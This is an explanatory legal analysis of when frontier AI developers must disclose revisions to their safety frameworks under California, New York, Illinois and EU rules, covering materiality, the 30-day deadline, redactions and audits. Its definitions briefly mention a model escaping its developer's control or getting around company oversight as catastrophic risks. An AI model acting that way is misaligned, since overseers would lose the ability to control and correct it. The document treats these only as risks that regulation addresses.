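# When developers must disclose changes to frontier AI safety frameworks: the rules in California, New York and the EU

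## Safety frameworks, the rules that cover them, and the four dates of a change

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models sets out how it tests those models for catastrophic risk and what it does when the tests show danger. The largest developers wrote the first ones voluntarily. California has required frameworks by law since 1 January 2026. New York will require them from 1 January 2027, and Illinois from 1 January 2028. In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice commits its signatories to keeping one.

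Developers revise their frameworks, and a revision can add or remove a safeguard. All four sets of rules require some disclosure of a revision, but they differ in who receives it and how soon. The timing matters most to anyone who wants to object before the developer starts working under the new text.

### What a framework contains

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". New York and Illinois use the same words. All three states define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological,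 radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A company's policy on biased outputs, for example, is not part of a framework under these definitions.

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address. The central one is capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer judges that a model could cause a catastrophe. A threshold might be the ability to guide someone with basic training through making a dangerous pathogen. The framework must also describe the mitigations that follow from the test results, such as filters on the model's answers or limits on who may use it. It must explain how the developer reviews the test results and mitigations before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house.

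Most of the other subjects concern the organisation around those decisions: the use of outside assessors, the response to safety incidents, internal governance, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs). The developer must also cover risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Each company also writes its own amendment procedure, because the framework must describe how the developer will revisit and update it, including any criteria that trigger an update.

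California's statute lists the subjects a framework must address but leaves the substance to the developer, setting no threshold and prescribing no particular safeguard. New York's wording is slightly more demanding because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's requires only a description of how it "approaches" them.

The EU rules specify more of what a framework must contain. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires a framework to divide each main risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The framework must describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the developer expects to pass the highest tier it has reached so far. It must also explain how the company decides that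 an updated framework is "confirmed", the Code's term for approved under the company's own governance procedures. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks. Three of them (weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks) resemble those on the state list. The fourth, large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour, has no equivalent on that list, so a company could change its framework under the Code by rewriting its manipulation tiers without changing anything the state laws cover.

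### Why a revision matters

Because developers decide what their frameworks contain, each framework also becomes a standard for enforcement against the developer that wrote it. In California, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois penalise the same failure.

A developer that can rewrite its framework can change what a state may penalise it for. Suppose a framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every model above a certain threshold before release. A company that skips the test has broken its framework and may face a penalty. If the company deletes the promise first, skipping the test no longer breaks the framework, and an enforcer would have to ask instead whether the company disclosed the deletion properly. The state laws put few limits on the content of a rewrite,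 so their main check is disclosure, with a published justification. The Code also limits content, requiring each signatory to keep its framework at least "state-of-the-art" and to justify why the risks it accepts are acceptable.

A revision can also change what the public learns about later models. When a large developer releases a new model in one of the three states, it must publish a transparency report summarising the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. If the developer has dropped an assessment from the framework, the next report may not cover it.

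Developers have good reason to revise their frameworks, because a framework that stayed the same while models improved would itself be a hazard. The state laws require a developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. Code signatories must assess theirs every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works.

### The four instruments

California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The framework duty applies only to large frontier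 developers, so a frontier developer whose revenue passes $500 million partway through a year takes on the duty at the start of the next. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use, but the statute does not require developers to send it their frameworks. The thresholds may change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

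New York's law is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment replaced the earlier article with one modelled on California's law, with the same two thresholds, so commentary from before the amendment may describe provisions that no longer exist. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

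In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services administers the act and can make rules under it. The Attorney General sues for penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office has opened registration for large developers. The registration document is called a "disclosure statement", but the act lists its contents as the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, so filing one does not disclose a framework. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026) describes a proposed successor law that would add independent audits and give regulators more authority over model development.

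Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The act uses the same thresholds as the California and New York laws. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York. The state's emergency management agency receives incident reports and risk summaries. Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of each large developer's compliance.

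Summaries of the Illinois act differ on when the framework duty begins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for both the framework duty and the audits. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the firm wrote before the governor signed the act, gives that date for "transparency reporting" and audits. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the framework duty but gives no later start date for it.

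Section 99 brings the act into force on 1 January 2027. Section 10(a), which requires developers to write, follow and publish a framework, opens with the words "Beginning January 1, 2028". Section 10(d), on audits, applies from the same date, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. No other part of section 10 has a delayed start. Davis Wright Tremaine is therefore right about the framework. A developer that took McDermott's phrase to cover the transparency reports on new models would start publishing them a year late, because section 10(c) requires them from 2027.

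Section 10(b), which covers changes to a framework, also has no 2028 date. Read literally, it requires a large developer that already has a framework, perhaps because California requires one, to publish material modifications under Illinois law from January 2027, a year before Illinois requires the framework itself. Alternatively, section 10(b) presupposes the framework that section 10(a) requires, and so applies only once section 10(a) does. The act does not resolve this. For a developer that already publishes its changes for California, the practical difference is whether a second attorney general could take enforcement action against it.

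The Commission published the EU Code in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act, the EU statute behind it, is binding, and providers that don't sign must show compliance another way. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to providers of models "with systemic risk", a status the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the state threshold and has no revenue test. The chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

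The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises providers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

In early December 2026, a large developer that revises its framework is subject to California's statute and, if it has signed, to the Code. New York's act takes effect within weeks.

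### Four dates in the life of a change

People speak of the day a framework "changed" as if there were only one. There are up to four:

- internal approval, when the people with authority inside the company adopt the new text (under the Code, when it is confirmed);
- the effective date, from which the developer acts under the new text;
- notice to an authority, when a regulator receives the new text or learns of the change;
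- publication, when the public can read it.

Here, "effective date" always refers to a framework, not a statute. It is the hardest of the four dates to observe from outside because it depends on what staff do, not on when a document appears. A developer may never notify an authority, since SB 53 does not require it.

For example, a developer might decide to have one outside laboratory examine each new model instead of the two its framework promised. The board approves the new text on 2 March, and staff start applying it on 3 March. The company informs a regulator on 9 March and posts the text on its website on 31 March. The regulator and the public both learn of the change after it has taken effect.

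The same company could have posted the text and informed the regulator on 2 March and set 1 April as the effective date, giving outsiders a month to read it and object. Alternatively, staff might have stopped hiring the second laboratory in mid-February, before the board voted. The effective date would then have come first, and the company would have spent two weeks in breach of the framework on its own website.

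The board's decision is identical in all three versions. Only a legal rule, or a procedure the company has bound itself to, can fix the order. The four instruments do fix some sequences, so their drafters clearly knew how to require one event to come before another. A developer covered by the state laws must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. A Code signatory must have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market.

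For changes to an existing framework, the state laws give developers 30 days to publish a material modification, and the Code gives them five business days after confirmation to give the AI Office access. Disclosure to the public or an authority before the effective date is prior notice. Disclosure that the law allows after that date is after-the-fact disclosure. The question for each instrument is whether any provision requires prior notice, or whether a developer may change its framework and act on the change before disclosing it.

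## Deciding whether a change has to be disclosed

Before working out the deadline, a developer has to decide whether a change must be disclosed. Under the state laws, this depends on which document the developer edited, whether the edit is material, and whether the framework itself changed or only the developer's practices. The EU Code has no materiality test, so its signatories can skip the hardest decision, which is whether an edit is material.

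### Which document the law covers

Some companies publish two safety documents, and the better-known one may not be the one they use to comply with the law. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since 2023. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and said the RSP would remain voluntary. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, keeps that division. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and that separate compliance frameworks cover statutory definitions such as California's.

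Anthropic can therefore rewrite the RSP without triggering the publication duty, as long as it doesn't change the compliance framework. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". This is true of commitments in the compliance framework but not of those that appear only in the RSP.

OpenAI also has two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is by its own terms the company's framework under the California law. The older Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) described this older document as the foundation of its approach.

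The two documents are linked because the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment. If OpenAI rewrote that appendix, an enforcer could argue that the appendix is part of OpenAI's statutory framework and that OpenAI had therefore modified the framework. OpenAI could reply that the law applies only to the document the company has designated.

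Google appears to use a single document, with no separate compliance framework. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI tentatively welcomed this, having seen no need for the separate frameworks Anthropic and OpenAI produced. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) grew out of voluntary commitments from 2024, but its assessments now cover any model in scope of the California, New York or EU rules. xAI stated in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that the document complies with California's law. The successor, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and adopts the EU Code's four main risks. At these three companies, editing the main safety framework therefore probably also changes the document used for legal compliance.

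Meta published or updated a fuller framework as the American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Whether Meta must disclose a change to that framework under SB 53 depends first on whether it uses the framework to comply with the law.

A document may count as a framework under SB 53 even if the company does not call it one. The statute defines a framework by its content, and a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk could fit the definition. However, the statute requires "a" framework that covers ten subjects, and a developer that publishes one complete document has met that requirement. The narrower reading, that only this document counts, seems stronger. Under the broader reading, every safety document a company published could become enforceable against it, which would give companies a reason to publish less.

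A voluntary policy can still have legal consequences. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whether in its framework or elsewhere, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that abandoned its voluntary policy but left the old text online could break that rule, even though it had no duty to publish the change.

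### What makes a change material

The state duty applies only to a "material modification", and none of the three laws defines "material". A court would probably borrow a test from another field, and securities law has the best-known one. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what companies must tell shareholders when asking for their votes, the US Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test, under which a fact was material if a shareholder *might* consider it important, because it worried that companies would bury shareholders in trivia.

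Nobody votes on a safety framework, so a court deciding whether a change is material would have to replace the reasonable shareholder with another reader. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that reporting should give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information, so that reader might be a regulator or an informed member of the public judging how well the developer controls catastrophic risk. Correcting a date would not be material to such a reader, but deleting a promise of outside testing would be, because the reader would have less reason to trust the test results.

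The reader-based test fits the provision better than a narrower test that covers only changes affecting the level of catastrophic risk. A developer might argue for the narrower test because SB 53 uses "materially" in this way elsewhere, when it describes a model that will "materially contribute" to mass harm. But the provision exists to inform people, and under the narrower test the developer would usually hold most of the evidence on whether it had to inform them. For example, a company could drop its outside reviewer, argue that its in-house tests are just as good, and treat the change as immaterial.

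The definition of catastrophic risk also gives developers some discretion. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, observed that the words "foreseeable" and "material" let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call unforeseeable or immaterial. Borgia was discussing which risks a company must address, but the same reasoning applies to changes. If a company decides that a risk is too remote to count, it can also argue that deleting the protocols for that risk doesn't change the framework the law requires.

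The test could also come from each company's own framework, which SB 53 requires to describe the criteria for updating it. If a company listed the kinds of edit it regards as material, the Attorney General could hold it to that list, because the company must comply with its own framework.

However, criteria for when a company should update its framework may not help it classify the resulting edits. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to a review every year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. This would not help a Google lawyer decide whether a draft edit is material. OpenAI commits to publishing its "material updates" but does not define the term either.

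The wording of SB 53 also counts against the idea that developers can define "material modification" themselves. The clause on update criteria requires developers to explain how they decide that a *model* has changed enough to need a new transparency report, but it contains no matching requirement for frameworks. The legislature could have left the meaning of "material modification" to developers in the same way, but it did not. A company's own definition is unlikely to excuse it from disclosures the statute requires, though it might commit the company to additional ones.

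New York could settle the question for its own law through rulemaking. California's law gives its agency no comparable power, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. A binding definition there would have to come from a court or the legislature. A New York rule would not bind a California court, but the court could adopt its reading of the same phrase.

A company might weaken a safeguard in five steps over a year, each too small to be material on its own. The California law has no rule for adding edits together. It is sensible to compare the new draft with the last version the company published with a justification, since that is the last full account readers received.

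A developer that is unsure whether it must disclose a change can publish it with little work, by posting the text and explaining the change. But the explanation is a record that critics and enforcers can use, which gives some companies a reason to call an edit immaterial. A company that decides not to publish should write down its reasons at the time. Vivek Mohan, a partner at Gibson Dunn, told Cybersecurity Law Report that developers should always maintain an "objectively reasonable narrative" for regulators and the public.

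An immaterial edit needs no justification and has no deadline of its own. The developer must still publish its framework, so it should eventually post the edited text on its website.

### Changes that leave the text alone

A developer can change its internal procedures without editing its published framework. Such a change is probably not a modification under SB 53 if the published description remains accurate. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented" protocols, which could include internal manuals. But developers must publish their frameworks, and it would be odd if the law required them to publish every manual.

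The more loosely a framework describes a practice, the more the company can change that practice without editing the framework. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" input from outside experts, so it could stop consulting them without changing the text. xAI writes that it uses "a set of benchmarks" to test its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks but doesn't name any there, so it could replace all of them. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to adjust the "alert thresholds" it uses to warn that a model may soon reach a dangerous level of capability. Some of these changes might appear in the next transparency report, which must also cover the involvement of outside evaluators.

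If a framework's text is precise, a company that departs from it breaches the framework. The publication rule does not require the company to announce the breach.

A new interpretation of unchanged text is harder to classify. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim and said that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. Anyone who checked only the framework would have missed the clarification.

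If a sentence in the framework could always be read the way the company now reads it, the company can say that it has modified nothing. If the new reading contradicts the words, the company has broken its framework. The hard cases are those where the words permit the new reading but most readers had understood them differently. For those readers, the effect is the same as an edit. A careful company would write its reading into the framework and then decide, as with any other edit, whether the change is material. Under the state laws, however, the duty to disclose is triggered by a modification, and a court might hesitate to find one in a document whose words had not changed.

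### Redacted passages

SB 53 lets a developer redact parts of what it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. New York has the same rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Marian Waldmann Agarwal, a partner at Morrison Foerster, told Cybersecurity Law Report that developers are likely to redact frameworks more heavily than transparency reports.

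The redaction rule limits what the public can see, but nothing in it exempts the hidden text from the duty to publish modifications. If a company makes a material change to a redacted paragraph about how it protects its model weights, it must publish the modified framework with a justification. The new version may look identical to the old one, and the company can redact parts of the justification too, so the public would learn that something had changed and perhaps little else. An investigator who later obtained the unredacted versions could compare them.

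A company might also redact a passage it had previously published. Its protocols would be the same as before, so it could argue that it has not modified the framework. It would still have to describe the redaction and give a reason for it.

### The Code's changelog

The European Commission's Code largely avoids disputes over whether a change is material, because it requires a changelog for "any update" of a signatory's framework. The changelog must describe how and why the framework changed, with a version number and the date of change. The version the AI Office sees must be unredacted.

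Read literally, the rule covers even a corrected typo. A line reading "corrected spelling in section 3" should be enough in that case, because under one of the Code's recitals the detail in documentation should be proportionate to the risk. The Code does not specify whether the "date of change" is the day the company approves the new text or the day staff start using it.

Under the Code, too, a company can change details of its processes without updating its framework, because the framework need contain only a "high-level description" of them. But signatories must keep that description up to date, so a company whose practice no longer matches it must revise it. Signatories must also interpret the Code's terms in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A company would therefore struggle to argue that "update" excludes a new interpretation of its framework that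 removes a safeguard.

The changelog duty does not by itself require developers to publish anything. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a public summary of the framework it maintains under the Code, and commits to publishing changelog entries only for material updates. To satisfy the Code, it would need to keep a complete changelog with the full framework. The AI Office could then see edits that don't change the public summary.

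### Six invented edits

The table shows how these rules apply to edits a company might make to the document it uses to comply. The three state laws share a column because they use the same test. Edits made only to a separate voluntary policy would not normally trigger a duty to disclose a framework change.

| Edit | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a misspelt word | No duty to justify the change or publish it by a deadline. | Changelog entry, version number and date. Access for the AI Office. |
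| Raises the capability threshold at which safeguards begin | Material on any likely test. Publish the new text with a justification. | As for the typo. The company must also justify why the risks it accepts under the new threshold are acceptable. |
| Deletes a promise that outside experts will review each model | Almost certainly material, though the company might argue that its own review is as good. | As for the typo. The framework must remain state-of-the-art without the promise. |
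| Decides that "deployment" no longer includes use by employees, without changing the text | Unclear. The company may deny that it has modified anything. If the text rules out the new reading, acting on it breaches the framework. | No changelog entry until the company updates the text, but it must update a description that is no longer accurate. |
| Requires two people to approve any access to model weights | Probably material, because a reader would consider it important. Publish with a justification. | As for the typo. |
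| Rewrites a redacted paragraph on security | Publish with a justification if material. The company may redact both. | As for the typo. The AI Office sees the paragraph in full. |

Deleting the outside review weakens the framework and the two-person rule strengthens it, but the procedure is the same for both because none of the four instruments treats weakening differently from strengthening. This makes practical sense, since many revisions do both at once, for example by raising a threshold while adding a safeguard below it, and a rule that applied only to weakening would give the company a reason to describe every revision as an improvement.

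The neutral rule does little to delay a company that wants to add a safeguard quickly, since the company can disclose the change afterwards. It also doesn't require anyone to say when a change weakens the framework. The developer writes both the justification required by the state laws and the changelog required by the Code, and can describe a deleted safeguard as a simplification in either.

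## Counting the 30 days in California, New York and Illinois

Once a developer decides that a change is material, it has 30 days to publish. Each state sets out this duty in a single sentence. In California, a large developer that "makes a material modification" to its framework must "clearly and conspicuously publish" the modified text and a justification "within 30 days". New York's sentence is the same except that it spells out the number. Illinois adds that the developer must publish "on its website". California and New York already require the framework itself to be on the developer's website, so the addition matters mainly for the justification, which a developer in those states could arguably publish elsewhere.

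None of the three sentences specifies the day the 30 days start or whether the company may act on the change before publishing it.

### The starting day

Other deadlines in the same laws have an explicit starting point. A California developer must report a safety incident within 15 days "of discovering" it. New York allows 72 hours from when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois developers must publish their audit reports within 30 days "after receiving" them. For framework changes, a reader has to infer the starting point from the rest of the sentence that sets the deadline, and the only event it mentions is making the modification.

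According to a National Law Review summary of the California law, a developer's framework must be "updated within 30 days of any material change". This suggests that a company may change its practice first and then has a month to update the framework. Under the statute, however, the 30 days are for publishing a framework that the developer has already modified. A company that followed the summary could be in breach of its own framework during that month.

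The day a developer "makes" a modification could plausibly be the day the people with authority approve the new text, the effective date stated in the document, or the day staff first act on the change.

Treating a framework as modified when the company approves the new text fits the laws' wording best. The laws define a framework as documented protocols, so modifying it means changing the document, which happens when the company adopts the new text. A draft in circulation is not yet a modification, because the company may still reject it. Approval also tends to leave a dated record, such as board minutes, that a regulator can ask for.

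Counting from the effective date in the document would let a company postpone its own deadline by writing in a later date. If it approved a text in March for use from June, the public might not learn of the decision until July. A developer might still prefer this reading. It could argue that the text modifies nothing until June, because staff must follow the old protocols until then. The old text on the website would also stay accurate until June.

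Counting the 30 days from first use is also a problem if staff start following a change before anyone has approved it, because the company has then departed from its framework without modifying it. First use makes more sense where a company has no formal approval step. For example, if a safety manager rewrites a protocol and the team adopts it the same day, that day may be the only date anyone can prove.

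Once the starting day is known, a general statute in each state governs the count: California's Code of Civil Procedure, New York's General Construction Law and Illinois's Statute on Statutes. Under all three, the count runs in calendar days, excludes the starting day and includes the last day. A deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next business day. The three states therefore produce the same deadline unless it falls on a holiday that only one of them observes.

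The table applies these rules to the earlier example, in which a company cuts its outside laboratories from two to one and its board approves the change on Tuesday 2 March 2027.

| What the company does | Deadline counted from approval | Deadline counted from first use |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the change on 2 March and applies it on 3 March | 1 April | 2 April |
| Approves the change on 2 March for use from 1 April | 1 April | 3 May, because 1 May is a Saturday |
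| Stops using the second laboratory on 16 February and approves the change on 2 March | 1 April | 18 March |

The choice of starting day matters little unless a company delays acting on a change, in which case it shifts the deadline by weeks. The safe course is to count from whichever event came first. This is usually little burden for the company, because by the time it approves a change, the new text exists and it only has to write the justification and make any redactions.

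### Why publication can come after the change

The wording of the clause favours disclosure after the change. The duty arises when a developer "makes" a modification, and the laws do not mention planning or proposing one. The developer must also publish the "modified" framework, which does not exist until the change has been made.

The drafters also could have required developers to publish changes before or when they take effect, since they made transparency reports due "before, or concurrently with" a model's deployment. New York goes further by barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current registration document on file. The modification clause contains no similar condition. On this reading, a company can approve a change on Monday, act on it on Tuesday and publish it four weeks later without breaking the clause.

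The best argument against this reading relies on the main framework duty, which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The four verbs share one object, so the framework a company complies with should be the same one it publishes. If the company in the example acts on its new text from 3 March but posts it on 31 March, then for four weeks it is not following the framework it has published. On this argument, the company may approve a new text at any time but may not act on it until the text is online.

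The argument has extra support in California, where the law "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The legislature's findings call for "timely and accurate information" for the government and the public, which a framework the company abandoned weeks ago does not provide. In *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), a case about lead in drinking water, the California Supreme Court wrote that civil statutes protecting the public generally receive a broad reading. That would help against a developer who might argue that courts should read a law with penalties narrowly. The argument is weaker in New York and Illinois because the operative sections of their laws contain no instruction to construe them liberally, though New York's findings also mention timely and accurate information.

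The obvious objection to the view that a company must always publish before acting is that the 30-day clause would then have little effect. It would still limit how long a company could keep an approved but unused text unpublished, and it would still require a justification, which the main duty does not mention. But disclosure is least urgent when a company has not started using its new text, so it would be odd to write a deadline mainly for that case. The justification also has the same deadline as the text, so the drafters evidently expected both to appear up to 30 days after the modification.

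California's Code of Civil Procedure also provides that a specific provision prevails over a general one when the two conflict, and the 30-day clause is the specific provision on modified frameworks. A court can use liberal construction to choose between meanings that the words allow, but it is much harder to use it to turn a deadline that follows a change into a condition that must be met before the change. The better reading in all three states is that developers may disclose a change after making it, though no court appears to have ruled on this.

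### Which version binds before publication

Even if a company may publish late, it needs to know which text to follow in the meantime. The penalty clauses apply to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Between approval and publication, "its own" framework could mean the text the board has adopted or the one on the website.

The framework is probably the adopted text rather than the published one. The definition of a framework requires documented protocols but does not mention publication. The 30-day clause also implies that the framework has already been modified when the developer publishes it. If this is right, the company that stops using its second laboratory on 3 March is complying with its framework, although a reader of its website would think it was in breach.

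The same rule can put a company in breach when it adds a safeguard. Suppose the board had raised the number of laboratories from two to three. If only two then examined a model released on 10 March, the company would have broken its framework, even though the version on its website still required only two. Outsiders could learn of that breach only from an employee or through an investigation.

An attorney general could reasonably argue that the published text binds the company until the company replaces it. Otherwise, a company accused of breaking its framework could defend itself by citing a change it had approved but not published. The 30-day deadline limits this risk, because a company that cited an unpublished change approved more than 30 days earlier would be admitting that it had missed the deadline.

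It is less clear which text governs from day 31 if the company still has not published. None of the three laws voids an unpublished modification, and all of them list failure to publish as a separate violation. This suggests that the new text stays in force and the company is penalized for the delay. But the company's right to rely on an unpublished text came from a clause that gave it 30 days, which have now passed. A court could reasonably hold it to the published version from then on.

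A company can avoid the dispute by following the stricter text on each point until it publishes the new version. In the example, it would keep using both laboratories until then. This requires at most a month of extra testing, which the company can end at any time by publishing.

### Whether a later edit can cure a breach

In the third row of the table, staff stopped using the second laboratory two weeks before the board approved the change. The company was in breach during those two weeks, even though the board later approved the change. Writing "effective 16 February" on the new text would not change this, because no document allowed the practice on that date.

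Some laws include a cure period, during which a company can escape a penalty by fixing the problem. California's consumer privacy law originally gave businesses 30 days to do so after they received notice of a violation. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act have no such period for breaches of a framework. The modification clause gives developers 30 days to publish a change, but it does not excuse conduct that came before the change.

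Fixing the problem quickly may still reduce the penalty, because in all three states the amount depends on the severity of the violation. A court would probably treat a lapse that the company found and reported as less serious than one it hid.

To justify the edit honestly, the company would then have to reveal that it changed its practice before it changed the framework. If it instead presented the change as starting on 2 March, it would risk a second violation for misleading the public about its compliance.

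A company that expects to need flexibility could write its framework to let a named executive approve temporary departures in writing, for stated reasons and a limited time. A departure that followed this procedure would comply with the framework. The three laws don't prohibit such a procedure, though a very broad one would weaken the framework's other commitments.

### Leaving the old version online

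All three states ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They also bar large developers from making materially misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban on statements about risk also covers frontier developers below the revenue threshold, but the penalties apply only to large developers. Both bans exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

In the example, the promise to use two laboratories is still on the company's website after the company has started using only one. This may break the rule, depending on whether the company "makes" a statement by leaving an old page online. The company could argue that it made the statement only when it posted the page, and that it was true then. An attorney general could answer that a framework page is a continuing statement to its readers, because the law requires the company to publish its framework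 there so that people can find out how it manages risk.

The attorney general's answer is more persuasive, but for the first 30 days, and no longer, the company has a good defence. If the legislature gave the company time to post the new text, it must have expected the old text to stay up in the meantime. Relying on this is reasonable, so the good-faith exception probably applies.

The defence covers only the old page. If a spokesperson tells a journalist on 10 March that two outside laboratories examine every model, the company has made a new statement that was false when it was made. The company would struggle to show good faith because its board had dropped the practice a week earlier. The same risk arises if a transparency report or a sales document presents the old framework as current.

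The statement "We comply with our framework" is harder to judge. It is true of the version the board adopted, but it would mislead anyone who can read only the old version. A careful company would avoid saying it until it has published the new version.

The company could remove most of the risk by posting a short notice above the old text, stating that it adopted a revised framework on 2 March and will publish it by 1 April. None of the three states requires such a notice.

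### Which version an Illinois auditor would test

From 2028, a yearly independent audit in Illinois must examine a developer's compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10 of the act. Section 10 contains the framework duty, the 30-day clause, the transparency reports and the rule against false statements. The audit does not cover the duty to report safety incidents, which is in section 15. The law firm Cooley describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the whole act.

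The act does not specify what period an audit covers or which version of the framework the auditor should use. Suppose the change from two laboratories to one happens in March 2028 and the auditor starts work in November. An auditor who checked compliance only with the version in force in November would miss any breach of the old version in January or February. That approach would also benefit a company that loosened its framework shortly before the audit.

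The better approach is to test each version for the part of the year when it was in force. Developers must comply with their frameworks every day, so a yearly audit of compliance makes most sense if it covers the year. The act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and American accountants already distinguish between the two approaches in SOC 2 reports, which assess how service companies protect data. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report tests how the controls worked over a period and takes account of significant changes during it. Type 2 is the closer model for an audit of whether a developer has complied.

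An auditor who divides the year this way must decide when the old version stopped applying. If it stopped at approval on 2 March, the company could use one laboratory from the next day. If it stopped at publication on 31 March, releasing a model between those dates with only one examination was a breach. The act doesn't specify which date applies, so an auditor should state which one they used and why.

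The auditor will at least be able to find out the dates, because the company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. These could include board minutes, instructions to staff and the laboratories' invoices. The audit report must describe any material deviation from section 10 and explain the reason for it. A departure in February should therefore appear in the report even if the company has since rewritten its framework to allow it.

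The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied", a looser test than the one in the penalty clause. A company that published its new framework two days late might satisfy the auditor and still have violated the law.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Cooley warns that these reports could become "roadmaps for regulators", because they may expose gaps between a company's documented policies and what it does. The reports may also arrive late, because the act requires a company to retain an auditor each year but sets no date for finishing the audit. The public might not read about a February 2028 departure until 2029.

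### Penalties and enforcement to date

A developer that mishandles a change to its framework can be penalized for failing to publish a compliant document, breaking the framework or making a false statement. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The laws don't explain how to count violations. Late publication probably counts as one violation, however long it lasts. New York and Illinois charge $1,000 a day when a developer fails to file its registration document, and their legislatures could have set a daily penalty for late frameworks too, but didn't. If a developer breaks a promise about testing, each model it released without the test might count as a separate violation.

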